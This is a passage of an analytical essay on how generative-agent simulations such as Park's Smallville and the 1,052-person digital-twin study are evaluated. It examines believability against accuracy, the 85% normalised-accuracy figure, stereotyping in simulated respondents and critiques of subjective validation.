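They also asked every agent whether it knew each of the others, and counted two agents as acquainted if both said yes. The share of possible pairs who were acquainted rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from 50 pairs to 222 in a town of 25 agents. In 6 of 453 answers (1.3%), an agent claimed to know somebody without any basis in its memory stream.

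This is a low rate, but the check covered less than it seems to. If 25 agents each answered questions about 24 others, there would be 600 answers, not 453. Most likely, 453 is the number of times an agent said yes. The 222 acquainted pairs would account for 444 of these, and the other nine would be cases where only one of the two agents claimed to know the other.

The researchers describe checking only the affirmative answers, so they would have missed an agent that denied knowing someone it had met. Rajiv made this sort of mistake about the election, so more than eight agents may have heard about Sam's candidacy. The check would also have missed embellishments like Isabella's invented announcement, because she did know about the candidacy and her answer would have counted as correct.

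### What agents say and what they do

Five of the 12 agents Isabella invited came to the party at Hobbs Cafe. Park and colleagues interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three said they had other commitments; Rajiv, for example, was busy with an upcoming show of his paintings. The other four had made no plan to go, but they said they were interested in the party, so someone who had only read the interviews might have expected nine guests.

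The four absentees are believable, since real people also express interest in parties they don't attend, but the architecture suggests a less human explanation. The software searches for memories related to the party when an interviewer asks about it, but plans an agent's day from general summaries of the agent and the previous day, both of which may omit the invitation. An agent can therefore express interest in a party that was never in its plans. Rajiv's excuse also deserves some caution, because the model produced it only when someone asked.

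Similarly, a language model can easily give a sensible answer when an interviewer asks what the agent would do if the bathroom were occupied. But in Smallville, some agents walked into the college dorm's only bathroom while somebody else was inside. It was for one person, but the model assumed it was shared because dorm bathrooms usually are. Other agents entered shops after closing time, and some began having lunch at the bar once they had learned where it was. The interviews could not reveal such mistakes because the questions described the situation, so the agent did not have to work it out.

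Isabella's interests also changed unexpectedly. Other residents suggested that she hold a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event at her party, and she rarely said no, although these ideas did not suit her character. When someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she replied that she was very interested in it. An evaluator who checked her memory stream would have found conversations to support this answer, so comparing an answer with the stream can't show that the agent has drifted away from the character that Park's team wrote.

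The second evaluation revealed problems that the rankings could not, but its figures come from a single two-day simulation, and another run might have produced two guests or ten. The researchers also had no figure for how many people would come to such a party in a real town, so a turnout of five out of 12 is weak evidence about the simulation's accuracy.

### Park's move to accuracy

As early as 2023, Park told Stanford HAI that designing policy would require accurate simulations, not just believable ones. In his October 2024 lecture, he described accurate simulations as "predictions of the future". He recommended believable agents for games, AI companions and rehearsal, and accurate ones for social science, urban studies and market research.

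He also told his students that making a simulation more accurate does not necessarily make it more believable. His example was emotion, which may be essential to the illusion of life but unnecessary for a good prediction. Inconsistency may be another example, because real people contradict themselves, but a simulation that reproduced their contradictions might seem badly made to an observer.

In the lecture, Park said he thought researchers could already evaluate simulations of whole populations, but that it was not yet clear whether they could do so for individuals. He called groups of interacting agents, like the residents of Smallville, "the real question", and he was not sure about them.

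His next large study was about individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 real adults in the United States. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. They then answered survey questions, completed a personality test, played economic games and took part in experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate the participant and compared its answers with the participant's own. The simulated people did not live in a town or meet each other.

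In a November 2026 revision, the team replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the share of participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, that each method matched. The last row shows test-retest agreement, or how often people gave the same answer when asked again two weeks later.

| Method | Answers matched |
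|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from a short self-written persona | 59.7% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews closed about half the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency, and interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds. The persona, a single paragraph like the one each Smallville resident started from, closed almost none of it. Such a paragraph may be enough to create a convincing shopkeeper, but here it gave the model very little information about how a particular person would answer.

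The comparison with Smallville is limited because Park, Zou and colleagues did not measure believability, so nobody knows whether observers would have found the more accurate simulations more convincing. The people of Smallville were also fictional, so their answers could not have been scored in this way.

### The 85% figure

The study is better known for another number. In its first version, Park, Zou and colleagues reported that the simulations replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people replicated their own. The simulations matched 68.85% of the answers, which is about 85% of the 81.25% that participants matched when replicating their own.

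Dividing by participants' own consistency is reasonable, since a simulation can hardly be expected to predict every change of mind. But the result is easy to mistake for the share of answers the simulations got right, which was 69%. On the revised figures, always choosing the most common answer would already score 59.3/79.5, or about 75%, without any information about the individual.

100% isn't a true ceiling either. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. They would agree with themselves 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always gave their usual answer would match their answer 90% of the time.

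### Where better information did not help

The economic games involved real money. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed the participants' choices by an average of 0.27 to 0.29. Guessing the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Interviews and surveys did not improve the simulations' accuracy.

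Park, Zou and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they behave when something is at stake. If so, the problem resembles the one with Isabella's absent guests, except that the words here came from real people.

Even when given interview and survey data, the simulations also overestimated the effects in five social science experiments by a median factor of 4.9. A designer prototyping an online forum, one of the uses Park's team proposed, might correctly learn from a simulation that a new moderation rule reduces abuse, but expect a far larger reduction than real users would produce.

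Other researchers have been more pessimistic. Gupta reported in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Science News, September 2026) that "digital twins", or simulations of particular people, do not yet replicate those people's views. She was almost certainly writing about *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, in which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared the twins' responses with those of the real people.

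The twins had an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 means a perfect match and random answers score 0.629. Simulations that used only 14 demographic facts, such as age and religion, scored 0.746, so hundreds of additional answers barely improved accuracy. The twins did somewhat better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but the average correlation was only about 0.20. An earlier test of the same kind of twin found a relative accuracy of 88%, calculated in much the same way as Park's 85%.

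Peng and colleagues also criticised the original 1,052-person study because its data were not public and they could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. In the revision, Park, Zou and colleagues compared every interview question with every survey question and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar. They also offered academic researchers access to the participants' survey responses.

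Park's team then ran some of Peng's tests on their own data. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the actual person 61% of the time, but with a generic simulation that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time, so rich information did make these simulations more individual. The two studies may differ partly because Peng's team asked about new and varied topics, whereas Park's team used survey answers to predict other answers from the same survey. Park, Liang and Bernstein founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

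In the revised study, simulations built from a short persona agreed more often with a demographic stereotype than with the real person, and adding interviews and surveys reversed this. Peng's twins tended towards stereotypes even though they were built from hundreds of answers. A press release on the science news site Scimex, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes twins that answered as an average woman instead of the individual woman they represented. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) also found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

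A believability ranking is poorly suited to catching stereotypes, because an evaluator who shares a stereotype will see nothing wrong with a character who conforms to it. Disney's animators drew deer as audiences imagined them, and a stereotyped character may be convincing for the same reason.

### When seeming real is enough

Many researchers have nonetheless relied on such judgements. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that used interacting language-model agents to simulate human behaviour, and found that 15 relied solely on "subjective validation", which includes both the opinions of human or AI judges and informal comparisons with known social patterns. Both Smallville evaluations were subjective by this definition, because the team also argued that the spread of news and the growth of friendships resembled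 real social life.

The count depends on one person's reading of the papers, as Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge in the journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025). Their main complaint, which does not depend on the exact number, is that a simulation can look realistic while the process that matters for the research question works quite differently from the real one.

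They apply the standard of operational validity, which means that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose. This standard is also the best defence of the Smallville study. A game designer wants players to believe in John Lin, and the direct way to test this is to ask people who have watched him. For this purpose, Isabella's invented announcement might do no harm unless a player came the next day to hear it.

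The defence is weaker when agents are used for rehearsal. Park's lecture mentions simulated patients and practice in resolving conflicts, but learners must later be able to use those skills with real people. The agents in Smallville were overly polite and cooperative, and Isabella hardly ever refused a suggestion. Someone who practised a difficult conversation with her might find her believable and still be unprepared for people who refuse.
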